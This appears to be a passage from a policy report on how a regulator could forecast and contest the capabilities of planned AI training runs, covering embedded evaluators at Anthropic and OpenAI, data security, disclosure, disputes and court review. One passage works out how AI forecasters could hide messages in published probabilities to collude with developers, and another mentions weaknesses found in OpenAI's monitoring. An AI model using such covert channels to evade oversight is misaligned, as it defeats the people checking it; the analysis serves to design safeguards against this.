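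**Reading on the premises.** METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried a version of this at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI accompanied on site. The researchers could examine internal code and documentation on devices that stayed in the building. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, so even closely supervised access can be productive.

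Short visits make it harder to notice what is missing. The two groups' investigation of the Hugging Face attack began as a two-day visit and grew to six days over three visits. Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them acknowledging that these agents have significantly worse judgement than human researchers. A training plan is much shorter than those transcripts, but the small-model results and logs behind it may not be.

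Abaluck would run the AI forecasters on a machine with no outgoing network connection. The machine would take in the developers' records and release only probabilities and, for the regulator, sealed explanations. Ordinary commercial access to a model would not be safe enough. For example, if Claude read all of OpenAI's code through Anthropic's own service, Anthropic might be able to reconstruct the code.

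The strongest forecasting models belong to the developers, and the government would need a copy of a model's parameters to run it on a sealed machine. Those parameters would also have to be kept secret, and they are probably worth more than any training plan. Open-weight models avoid this problem but tend to be weaker.

A probability can also carry a hidden message. To make collusion harder, Abaluck would keep developers from knowing which models assess them. But suppose, as an invented example, that the machine publishes 40 probabilities about a developer every day, each rounded to the nearest 5 per cent. Each number has 21 possible values and can carry log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. In a year they could carry 8 kilobytes, enough for about three pages of text describing a training method. Weekly updates would reduce this to about 1 kilobyte. These are upper limits, because a forecaster that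 encoded messages in its probabilities would soon look inaccurate.

The sealed explanations are harder to manage, because officials must read them to tell a sound forecast from a mistake, and in doing so may learn the secrets that the machine was meant to protect. Abaluck also calls for regular audits to confirm that developers supply complete records, so people would still have to look at some of the original records.

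Under a **full filing**, the regulator keeps a copy of the developer's plan and can repeat the calculation at any time. Another agency or a court could check the work later. Only this arrangement prevents the developer from cutting off access partway through, but it also depends most on the government's own security.

### What developers promised on embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and assess its training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge. In November, Amodei proposed requiring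 embedded evaluators by law.

Both companies had previously kept more control over what evaluators could publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve the published account. In the July pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

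The September promises did not settle who would control publication. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

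The White House accord of September, which the leading developers signed, includes independent evaluation but does not say how to conduct it.

### The terms in force

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

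Reports differ on whether METR can learn the architecture of Anthropic's models. Reuters says the architecture is off limits to METR, along with customer data and legally privileged information, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) also reports that staff may not share details of it. An earlier version of the Reuters story, published by CNA as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says only that Anthropic may redact certain architecture details. The difference matters because a forecaster needs to know about architectural changes.

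METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

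METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see that METR and Anthropic disagree, but they have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish.

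OpenAI's terms are narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out several of the conditions:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
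- Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
- METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

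Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes, rightly, it seems, that they fall well short of employee-level access.

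None of these four projects forecasts what a planned model will be able to do, but they show what a regulator should settle before its own staff start work at a developer: which employees they can speak to alone, whether they can see the architecture and computing logs, and whether they can reveal that the developer withheld something. Private evaluators also depend on the developer's goodwill. METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders influenced how they wrote and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. A regulator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

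### One store of every developer's plans

If every developer filed its full plan with one agency, a single break-in could expose every plan. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. In 2016 hackers broke into the system that companies use to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the commission, traders made at least $4.1 million by trading on the stolen information before at least 157 earnings announcements.

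Attackers are already interested in AI evaluators. METR (2026) reports that someone stole a key to its accounts for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A government archive of training plans would be a much more attractive target.

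The plans are already at risk, because each developer keeps its own on networks that many employees use, and a government store would add to that risk. Suppose each of five developers has a 5 per cent chance a year of losing its plan, and the store has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing all five (invented figures). On average, the developers would lose 0.25 plans a year by themselves, and the store would add 0.1. If the government's security were no better than theirs, the store would double the expected loss. This calculation understates the danger, because a thief with all five plans could compare them and see which methods the best developers had in common.

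Another reply is that a plan is less useful to a thief than a finished model. Before training, the new model has no parameters to steal, and someone with the plan still needs chips, data and skilled staff. This is reassuring about criminals but much less so about a foreign state that has all three.

The best protection is to store less. A desk team needs the numbers in the training plan and a table of small-model results, but seldom needs the developer's code. It could read the most sensitive documents at the company, delete details it will not need to score the forecast, and keep each developer's file on a separate offline machine so that rivals' secrets are never stored together.

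### What the regulator can publish

Publishing the exact forecast can reveal part of the developer's plan. Suppose the regulator announces that it expects a score of 60 per cent before the new post-training, and its published method uses a slope of 1.5. Anyone who knows that the predecessor scored 30 per cent can use the formula to calculate that the new run will use about 6.8 times as much compute, which is close to the true figure of 6.7. If the regulator instead announces a range of 50 to 70 per cent, the same calculation gives a range of about 4 to 13 times.

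Publishing a forecast as a range protects the developer's plan and reflects the uncertainty more accurately. It does less to prevent insider trading, because officials still know the exact figure. These officials should not be allowed to trade in AI companies or their suppliers, and the regulator should release any forecast to everyone at the same time, outside trading hours. Somebody can profit from a leak until the forecast is public, so a longer delay increases the risk.

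Publishing the forecast only after the developer has released the model removes most of the commercial risk, since the model's real abilities are then known. But the public gets no warning, and sceptics may suspect the regulator of changing its forecast afterwards. The regulator can rule this out by publishing a hash of the forecast document on the day it is made. The document should include a long random number, because otherwise a rival could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. When the regulator later releases the document, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that it is the original.

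Any delay in publishing a forecast needs a fixed limit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they are published. That is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit if it were published before it was fixed, but an open-ended delay to a forecast could last until the training run had finished.

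A regulator protects the developer best by publishing only its forecasting method, provided it leaves out any slope or algorithmic gain it estimated from private results. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but a forecast whose basis is secret has the same weakness. Publishing the method would not let outsiders check the forecast for a particular company, but they could test the method on open projects such as Marin, where the training records are public.

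## When the regulator and the developer disagree

In the invented plan, the developer puts the chance that its model will cross the danger line at 20 per cent, while the regulator puts it at 43 per cent. They agree on the compute, the slope, the danger line and the likely size of their errors. But the regulator expects the new post-training to add 8 points to the hacking score, while the developer expects it to add nothing beyond what the predecessor's post-training achieved. This difference accounts for the whole gap. The two sides should look for such a cause before they argue about whose forecast to use, because they may be able to test it.

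### Finding the cause of the gap

The regulator and the developer should each file a forecast before seeing the other's, because a developer that knows the regulator's figure can choose a lower one as a starting point for negotiation. If neither side wants to file first, they can exchange hashes of their forecasts and then the forecasts themselves. Each forecast should list every assumption and its value, because the other side can't check a probability without them.

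Some disagreements arise because the regulator and the developer have different information. The developer may have small-model results that the regulator has never seen, or the regulator may be working from an old version of the plan. Sharing the missing documents usually settles these disagreements. Others arise because the two sides are forecasting different quantities. For example, the developer may forecast the score at its standard test budget, while the regulator forecasts the score a well-funded attacker could get. Both forecasts may be right, so the two sides have to agree on which quantity to forecast and recalculate.

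In the dispute over post-training, the regulator and the developer have the same facts and are answering the same question, but they disagree about how to predict a score from those facts, so more documents may not help resolve the dispute.

To measure how much each difference contributes, the regulator can put the developer's assumptions into its own calculation one at a time. Here, replacing the 8-point gain with zero lowers the regulator's figure from 43 per cent to 20 and closes the gap. With two or more differences, each one's contribution depends on the order of the changes. Suppose the developer had also drawn the danger line at 75 per cent instead of 70, which would have lowered its forecast to 11 per cent. Adding the post-training gain first raises that to 28 per cent, and moving the line then raises it to 43. Moving the line first raises it to 20 per cent, and adding the gain then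 raises it to 43. Post-training therefore explains either 17 or 23 points of the 32-point gap. It is the larger cause in both cases, so the two sides should discuss it first.

The developer could test its assumption before the run starts by applying part of the new post-training to the predecessor's pre-trained model, which it still has, and checking whether the score rises above 30 per cent. A quarter of the planned stage would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on this smaller model, or 6 per cent of the full run. The developer's 40,000 chips could finish it in about a week, at a cost of about $19 million. On the regulator's assumptions, the score should rise by about 4 points. If both versions attempt each of the 100 tasks 40 times, chance would typically shift the difference between their scores by only about 1 point, so a 4-point gain would be detectable. Because the older model may respond less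 to the new method than its successor will, a clear rise would be stronger evidence for the regulator's view than no rise would be for the developer's.

These discussions need a deadline, because a developer could prolong them until the regulator runs out of time, and a regulator could use them to delay a training run that it has no power to refuse. Both original forecasts should stay on file even if the two sides later agree, so that someone can compare their accuracy over the years.

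### When the gap changes the decision

Under the break-even rule used earlier for the invented plan, a precaution that costs *K* is worth taking when the probability of the dangerous capability is greater than *K*/*H*, where *H* is the harm the precaution would avert if the model had that capability.

Stricter security that costs $100 million and would avert $1 billion of harm has a *K*/*H* of 10 per cent. Both forecasts are above that, so either one justifies the security, and the regulator can require it without first resolving the disagreement about post-training. A three-month delay that costs $300 million and would avert the same harm has a *K*/*H* of 30 per cent, and only the regulator's forecast justifies it. The difference between the forecasts affects the decision only when *K*/*H* lies between them.

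At 30 per cent, the two mistakes cost about the same on average. If the regulator is right and the run goes ahead without a delay, this saves $300 million but allows an expected $430 million in harm that a delay would have averted, a net loss of $130 million. If the developer is right and the regulator imposes the delay anyway, the delay costs $300 million and averts an expected $200 million in harm, a net loss of $100 million. The public bears most of the first loss and the developer bears the second, so they are unlikely to agree on which mistake to risk.

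These figures also show what the $19 million experiment is worth. If each side is equally likely to be right, the best choice without more information is to delay, at a cost of $300 million. If an experiment settled the question, the regulator could delay only when its own forecast was right, and the average cost would fall by $50 million to $250 million. The actual experiment is imperfect and would save less, but it would probably still save more than it costs.

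The experiment only needs to show whether post-training adds more than about 3.7 points. Above that, with the other assumptions unchanged, the chance of crossing the line exceeds 30 per cent. The two sides don't need to agree on whether the gain is 5 points or 8, since either would justify the delay.

Planning for a stronger model than anyone expects also makes the gap matter less. *Certified Safe* would require safeguards during training to include a buffer, so that they still work if the model is somewhat more capable than forecast. A developer that expected its model to score 60 per cent but installed protection suited to a score of 68 could keep its own forecast and still satisfy the regulator. The buffer costs money, and it works much better for security than for a delay, which can't be made slightly stronger in the same way.

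### Rules for deciding

If the gap remains and affects the decision, someone must have final authority. The table applies five possible rules to the hypothetical three-month delay.

| Rule | Figure used | Delay at *K*/*H* of 30%? | Who pays for a false alarm | Who pays for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's forecast prevails | 43% | Yes | Developer and its customers | Public |
| More cautious forecast prevails | 43% | Yes | Developer and its customers, more often | Public, less often |
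| Average of the two | 31.5% | Yes, narrowly | Developer and its customers | Public |
| Outside panel | The panel's own | Depends on the panel | Developer, plus whoever funds the panel | Public |
| Staged start with a test | Test result | Only if the model fails the test | Developer, through idle chips | Public, including during the early stages |

If the regulator's forecast always prevails, the regulator can get the decision it prefers by choosing high assumptions. The developer's best response is to withhold whatever would raise the estimate, or to send thousands of pages just before the deadline. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. These are reasons to distrust both the regulator's forecast and the developer's. The paper also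 assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at setting detailed rules. If so, a regulator may do better to make the developer defend its forecast than to replace it.

*Certified Safe* would have the developer file expected scores for several points in training, each with a tolerance range, and a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials examine the reasoning. The board doesn't have to make its own forecast, but it will probably refuse permission if it can't verify the developer's reasoning. Overestimating the model's ability means paying for unnecessary safeguards, while underestimating it risks a pause halfway through the run. A developer could exploit the scheme by filing a range so wide that no result could fall outside it, and *Certified Safe* accepts wide ranges for particularly novel models, which are also the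 hardest to predict.

Under OpenAI's proposed framework for CAISI, the developer would effectively make the final decision on release. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that CAISI would have to evaluate each model but could not block its deployment. A similar rule for training would leave the public to bear the harm whenever a developer wrongly predicted that a model would stay below the line. A government could shift some of that burden to the developer by letting it skip a disputed delay if it posted a bond, which it would lose if the finished model crossed the line. With a $1 billion bond, a developer that believed its own forecast of 20 per cent would expect to lose $200 million, so it would post the bond rather than accept a delay that cost $300 million. A developer that privately believed the chance was 43 per cent would expect to lose $430 million and would accept the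 delay. The bond would have to depend on a test the developer couldn't rig, and losing it would not undo a serious attack.

In practice, choosing the more cautious forecast hardly differs from letting the regulator decide. The developer's forecast counts only when it is higher, so a developer that wants to avoid a delay will file a low one. The rule also overestimates risk when both sides are honest. If two forecasters are right on average but typically err by 10 percentage points in either direction, the higher forecast will be about 6 points too high on average. With five forecasters, the highest will be about 12 points too high. The extra false alarms would burden developers and their customers.

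Averaging the two forecasts gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. The developer could file 5 per cent instead of 20, lowering the average to 24 and avoiding the delay. A regulator that expected this could file 60 per cent and raise the average to 32.5. After a few rounds, neither forecast would be informative. Averaging works better among people with no stake in the answer. AI Futures Project proposes that several outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government use a weighted average with the same weights for every company. Fixed weights stop an official from favouring the most pessimistic assessor when a company the official dislikes applies. A median would also limit the influence of one extreme estimate.

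An outside panel also has weaknesses. AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and thinks it is hard to build an institution that can resist. It also considers risk assessments more open to government abuse than a limit on compute, which applies to every company equally. A regulator could choose panel members who share its views, and members might hope to work for a developer later. Each member also has to read the training plan. One way to discourage extreme claims is to make the panel pick one of the two filed forecasts unchanged, as arbitrators do in American baseball salary disputes, so that each side has a reason to file a figure that a neutral expert would find plausible. But if both figures are poor, the panel must still choose one.

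In a staged start, the developer begins the run and stops at an agreed point for a test. This replaces some of the argument with evidence if the test comes at the right time. A test halfway through pre-training would provide no evidence about the disputed 8 points. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers apply techniques such as fine-tuning to each intermediate model before testing it, which would help. In the invented plan, the best time to test is probably about a quarter of the way through post-training.

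By then the developer would have spent almost $190 million on pre-training and would press hard to continue. It could also save its most effective training tasks until after the test. The regulator could abuse the arrangement by setting a pass mark that no useful model would meet, or by taking weeks to report the result. Idle chips cost the developer about $3 million a day, so a two-week wait would cost about $40 million. That is much cheaper than a three-month delay, but the public bears the risk that a dangerous model may exist, and someone could steal it, before the regulator acts. The two sides should settle the test, the pass mark and the regulator's deadline before the run starts.

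### How the Federal Reserve and the banks do it

The US Federal Reserve has years of experience with such disputes. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required annual stress tests of large banks. The Fed designs a hypothetical severe recession, collects confidential data on each bank's loans and trading, and uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose. The result sets part of that bank's capital requirement, the amount of shareholders' money it must keep available to absorb losses.

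A hypothetical bank starts with capital equal to 12 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. In the Fed's scenario this falls to 9 per cent. The bank plans to pay dividends worth 0.5 per cent of those assets over the coming year. Its stress capital buffer is the fall plus the dividends, or 3.5 per cent, which it must hold on top of a 4.5 per cent minimum. If it has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point the Fed adds to its estimate of the fall raises the required capital by $10 billion. A bank below its requirement faces limits on shareholder payouts and executive bonuses, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains.

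The largest banks also have to run their own tests on the Fed's scenario and publish a summary. This produces two forecasts from the same scenario, but only the Fed's sets the buffer. In 2023, Bank of America and Citigroup each said they were asking the Fed why its result differed from theirs. Bank of America traced the difference to the treatment of a category of gains and losses that includes those on securities it still held, and Citigroup traced it to non-interest income. Each bank could name a single line in the accounts because both forecasts had the same structure. An AI regulator could make the same kind of comparison possible by giving the developer a standard form for its assumptions.

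A bank can ask the Fed to reconsider its buffer within 15 days, and the Fed should answer within 30. In 2020, five banks asked, and the Fed left all five results unchanged. In 2024, Goldman Sachs persuaded the Fed to lower its buffer from 6.4 to 6.2 per cent because the Fed's model had treated some past expenses as likely to recur. The procedure can correct such errors, but the Fed is reviewing its own work, and a bank that can't see the model has trouble showing what is wrong with it.

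In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would change its stress tests, citing recent developments in administrative law. Banking groups sued soon afterwards. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that they argued the Fed should publish its scenarios for public comment before using them. Hintze (2026) adds that the suit complained of opaque models and volatile results. The results do vary a good deal from year to year. In the 2025 test, the banks' common equity Tier 1 capital ratio, which counts mainly shareholders' money, fell by 1.8 percentage points in the severe scenario, compared with 2.8 points the year before.

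The Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, agreed with the banks on much of this. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes her as disappointed that the Fed had addressed long-standing problems "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". An AI regulator would do better to set up a way to challenge its method before anyone sues.

In April 2025, the Fed proposed basing each bank's buffer on the average of its last two stress test results. In October, it proposed opening its models to public comment. It promised in a memo to document each model's equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, along with the alternatives staff had considered (Federal Reserve, 2025). According to KPMG's summary of the proposal, the Fed would publish this documentation by 15 May each year and the draft scenarios by 15 October of the year before, and would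 have to answer every substantive comment on a material change to a model. In February 2026, the Fed froze existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public feedback (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging will begin in 2028. The Fed expects the changes to halve the typical year-to-year movement in capital requirements without materially altering the total (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). On 3 December the banking groups told the court that they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). The Fed therefore avoids a judgment, and other agencies will not learn from the case whether they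 must publish a forecasting model for comment.

Averaging should have about this effect because consecutive averages share a year. The average for 2028 uses the results of 2027 and 2028, and the next one uses those of 2028 and 2029, so the change between them is half the difference between the 2029 and 2027 results. If each year's result varies independently, the typical change is half as large as before. The drawback is that a bank that becomes riskier has to meet only half of the increase in the first year.

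Averaging would be a bad idea for AI models. The Fed tests the same bank every year, and part of the change in the bank's results is noise. But a new AI model is a different product from its predecessor, and most of the difference between their scores is real. Averaging the predecessor's 30 per cent with the new model's forecast of 68 per cent would give 49 per cent, which is far below the danger line and describes neither model.

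Another part of the Fed's new rules could transfer to AI more easily. The Fed will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks and use whichever causes the larger loss. An AI regulator could forecast a model's score both from compute and from the trend in past tests, then plan its safeguards for the higher forecast. It would have to accept some extra false alarms, as it would if it relied on the more cautious of two forecasters.

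### The argument about publishing the model

Supporters of disclosure think that outsiders will find mistakes. Stephen Miran, then a Fed governor, wrote that the stress test had been obscure from the start and had never faced the scrutiny that disclosure and public comment would bring, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. Goldman's successful request is a small example of what scrutiny can find, since it concerned only one bank's expenses. Publishing the models would let all banks and independent economists look for errors that affect every bank.

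The objection is that banks could use the same knowledge to get a better result without becoming safer. The Fed gave this reason in 2019 when it declined to publish its models in full. Suppose a bank holds $50 billion each of two kinds of loan, and both would lose 6 per cent in a severe recession. The Fed's model predicts losses of 4 per cent on one kind and 8 per cent on the other. Its total for the bank, $6 billion, is correct because the errors cancel. Once the bank knows the coefficients, it can replace all its loans of the second kind with loans of the first. The model now predicts losses of $4 billion, but the bank would still lose $6 billion in a severe recession. Other banks will do the same, so a model that was right on average will underestimate losses across the industry.

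Michael Barr, the Fed governor who voted against the final rules for bank stress tests, said they would significantly weaken the test and leave the financial system relying on one that lacked credibility. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, calls the test an increasingly hollow exercise. He wants the Fed to stop using it to set capital requirements and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Companies have much less reason to game a capability forecast that has no automatic consequences, but the regulator also has less power to act on it.

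A developer could also adjust its plan to suit a published formula. Suppose the developer in the invented plan moves 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP from pre-training to post-training without changing the total. The regulator's compute formula now predicts 53 per cent instead of 60. Its post-training curve predicts a gain of only 9 points instead of 8, because the curve has begun to level off. The expected score falls from 68 to 62 per cent, and the chance of crossing the line falls from 43 per cent to about 25. The developer avoids the three-month delay, but if the new post-training works better than the regulator's curve assumes, the finished model may be as dangerous as the original would have been.

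There are reasons to expect AI developers to exploit flaws in a regulator's model less than banks do. A bank can exchange one loan for another at little cost, but a developer that designs its most expensive product around a government formula may end up with a worse product than its rivals. An AI regulator will also discover errors much sooner, because the developer's model will exist within months and anyone who tests it can see whether the forecast was too low. The Fed's hypothetical recession almost never happens, so a bank may exploit a flaw in the Fed's model for years.

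The Fed also worried in 2019 that banks would copy its models instead of building their own. If AI developers simply submitted the result of the regulator's formula, the two forecasts would always agree, and the regulator would learn nothing from comparing them. The regulator could publish its general method and definitions for comment each year but require developers to explain how they made their own forecasts. It should still keep the test tasks secret.

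### Contesting a classification in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a formal procedure for a related disagreement, over whether a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose such a risk because they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Under Article 52, a developer notifying the Commission of such a model can argue that it is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds that the developer hasn't substantiated its arguments, the classification stands.

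The Commission's guidelines allow forecast benchmark scores as evidence, so the developer can use the procedure before training and argue from small models and scaling laws, much as a regulator would. But the guidelines do not guarantee that a forecast will be enough, and the Commission can reject one without making its own. If the two sides disagree, the presumption stands unless the developer's evidence is good enough to overturn it.

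The developer of the invented model would have a weak case. Its training run is 15 times the threshold. Its 20 per cent figure concerns one danger line on one set of hacking tasks, whereas the Act compares the model's general capabilities with those of the most advanced models. If the best existing models scored 55 per cent on those tasks, a forecast of 60 would support the classification. A developer would have a stronger case with a model trained for a narrow purpose, such as transcribing speech in many languages, if that model counted as general-purpose at all. The developer could forecast poor scores on reasoning, coding and science, and show that even the top of each forecast range was well below the scores of the most advanced models.

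A developer might also cite Caputo's criticism of thresholds based on pre-training scale, but the Commission could use the same criticism to justify designating a model below the threshold. If pre-training compute misses much of what makes a model strong, a large model may be weaker than its compute suggests, but a small one may be stronger. The Commission can designate models below the threshold on other grounds, including their benchmark results and number of users.

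Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. It also doesn't say that the developer's duties are suspended while the developer waits, so a cautious developer would comply from the start and stop only if its challenge succeeded. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. Test results from the finished model would be one such reason, and they are likely to be the best evidence for a developer that lost the earlier dispute because of a forecast.

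The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul a final decision. European judges usually leave complex technical judgements to the Commission, but they do examine its evidence. *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) concerned a merger that the Commission had blocked because of the merger's predicted effects. The Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the conclusion. The Commission, which had lost in the lower court, also lost its appeal. Judges would probably examine a prediction about an AI model at least as closely.

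### What a forecast would need to survive in a US court

A US court would first ask whether Congress had given the regulator the power it used. No current federal law clearly allows an agency to delay a training run because of a forecast. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post argued that no statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or limits on capabilities, and that the Defense Production Act exists to increase production, not to restrain it. A developer's lawyers would make the same argument. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. If legislators want forecasts to have legal force, the bill should therefore say so and state what the regulator may do when a forecast is high.

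A developer probably couldn't challenge a purely advisory forecast from CAISI in court, even if the forecast embarrassed it, because courts generally hear challenges only to final agency actions with legal consequences. The developer could challenge an order to delay the training run, and the forecast behind that order would then become part of the case.

Judges would ask whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, rather than make their own forecast. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to the decision. The same year, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, it told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its area of expertise. The Court in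 that case upheld an agency's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation, partly because the agency had openly considered the uncertainty.

*FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) suggests that courts may accept a regulator's forecast even when it rests on little data. The Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its media ownership rules after predicting that this would probably not harm ownership by women and minorities. Its data were sparse, but the Supreme Court accepted the prediction because the agency had acknowledged the gaps, asked for better evidence and received little. An AI regulator that requested a developer's small-model results and didn't get them would want a record of the request.

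But courts' deference to an agency's formula has limits. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected the EPA's use of a general model of how pollutants spread through the air for a chemical that is solid at room temperature, because it found no rational connection between the model and the chemical's known behavior. A developer whose new model has a very different architecture could make the same objection to a slope estimated from older models. The regulator would need evidence that the old slope still applied, or a wider range that allowed for the chance that it didn't.

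Another appeals court decision, *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), comes close to giving instructions for agencies that rely on models. The judges accepted the EPA's use of a complicated computer model of the electricity industry, but said an agency using such a model should disclose its assumptions and data, consider comments, admit uncertainty, and take responsibility for the decision itself instead of leaving it to the computer. The last requirement would matter if the regulator used AI forecasters, because an official would have trouble defending a decision if the only justification was that several models had produced the same estimate of 43 per cent.

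The table applies these requirements to the invented delay.

| A judge's question | What the regulator's file should contain |
|---|---|
| Does the law allow this? | The statutory power to delay a run because of predicted ability |
| Did the regulator consider the evidence? | The training plan, the small-model results, the developer's 20% forecast and a reply to each objection |
| Does the method fit this model? | Reasons for applying the old slope and post-training curve to the new design |
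| Did it admit the uncertainty? | The 12-point standard deviation and its basis, with results for other danger lines |
| Does the forecast support the decision? | The calculation of *K*/*H*, and the finding that any gain above 3.7 points justifies a three-month delay |
| Are these the original reasons? | Dated documents from before the decision |

The last row reflects the rule from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) that a court judges an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted. A regulator can't defend a weak forecast with a better one its lawyers commissioned afterwards. In the invented case, the regulator's reply to the developer's main objection is therefore the most important document in the file. If the regulator had asserted an 8-point gain and ignored the developer's reasons for expecting none, it could lose in court even if the model later scored 80 per cent.

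Secrecy makes disputes harder to resolve when the regulator has estimated the slope from rivals' confidential results, because the developer has a strong claim to see the calculation used against it. A judge can seal the records and let only outside lawyers and experts read them. The regulator can reduce the problem by also calculating the forecast without the rivals' data. If that forecast is still above 30 per cent, the regulator can base its decision on the version the developer can check.

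The regulator also needs a fair process for adopting its general method. If it wants to make a formula binding on every developer, it will usually have to publish a draft and answer comments first, which was the central issue in the banks' lawsuit. A judgement about one company's plan normally doesn't need that process. Publishing the method even when it doesn't have to would make the regulator's later decisions easier to defend, but would also make the formula easier to game.

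An ordinary lawsuit would probably outlast a three-month delay. The developer would therefore ask the judge to suspend the order at once, and the ruling on that request could decide the dispute in practice. The judge would consider how likely the developer was to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, and what the public interest required. The regulator might have only days to respond, so its file has to be complete when it issues the order. If the developer won the lawsuit, the court would normally send the decision back to the regulator to reconsider, but the training run might already have finished by then.

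## Revising the forecast during training and scoring it afterwards

The invented run lasts about 109 days, 65 for pre-training and 44 for post-training. The developer learns more about the model as the run proceeds, and the regulator can use the same evidence to revise its forecast. It should still keep the original forecast, because the decision to let the run start depended on it.

### What becomes known during the run

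The loss is the earliest evidence because the developer's computers record it continuously. With the formula and invented constants used earlier, the loss should be about 1.877 after a quarter of the 60 trillion tokens, 1.871 after half and 1.866 at the end. The real curve will differ slightly because developers usually make smaller parameter updates towards the end of pre-training, which lowers the loss late in the run. Before the run starts, the developer should therefore file the curve it expects, with the loss measured on a fixed set of texts so that a change in the training data doesn't distort the comparison.

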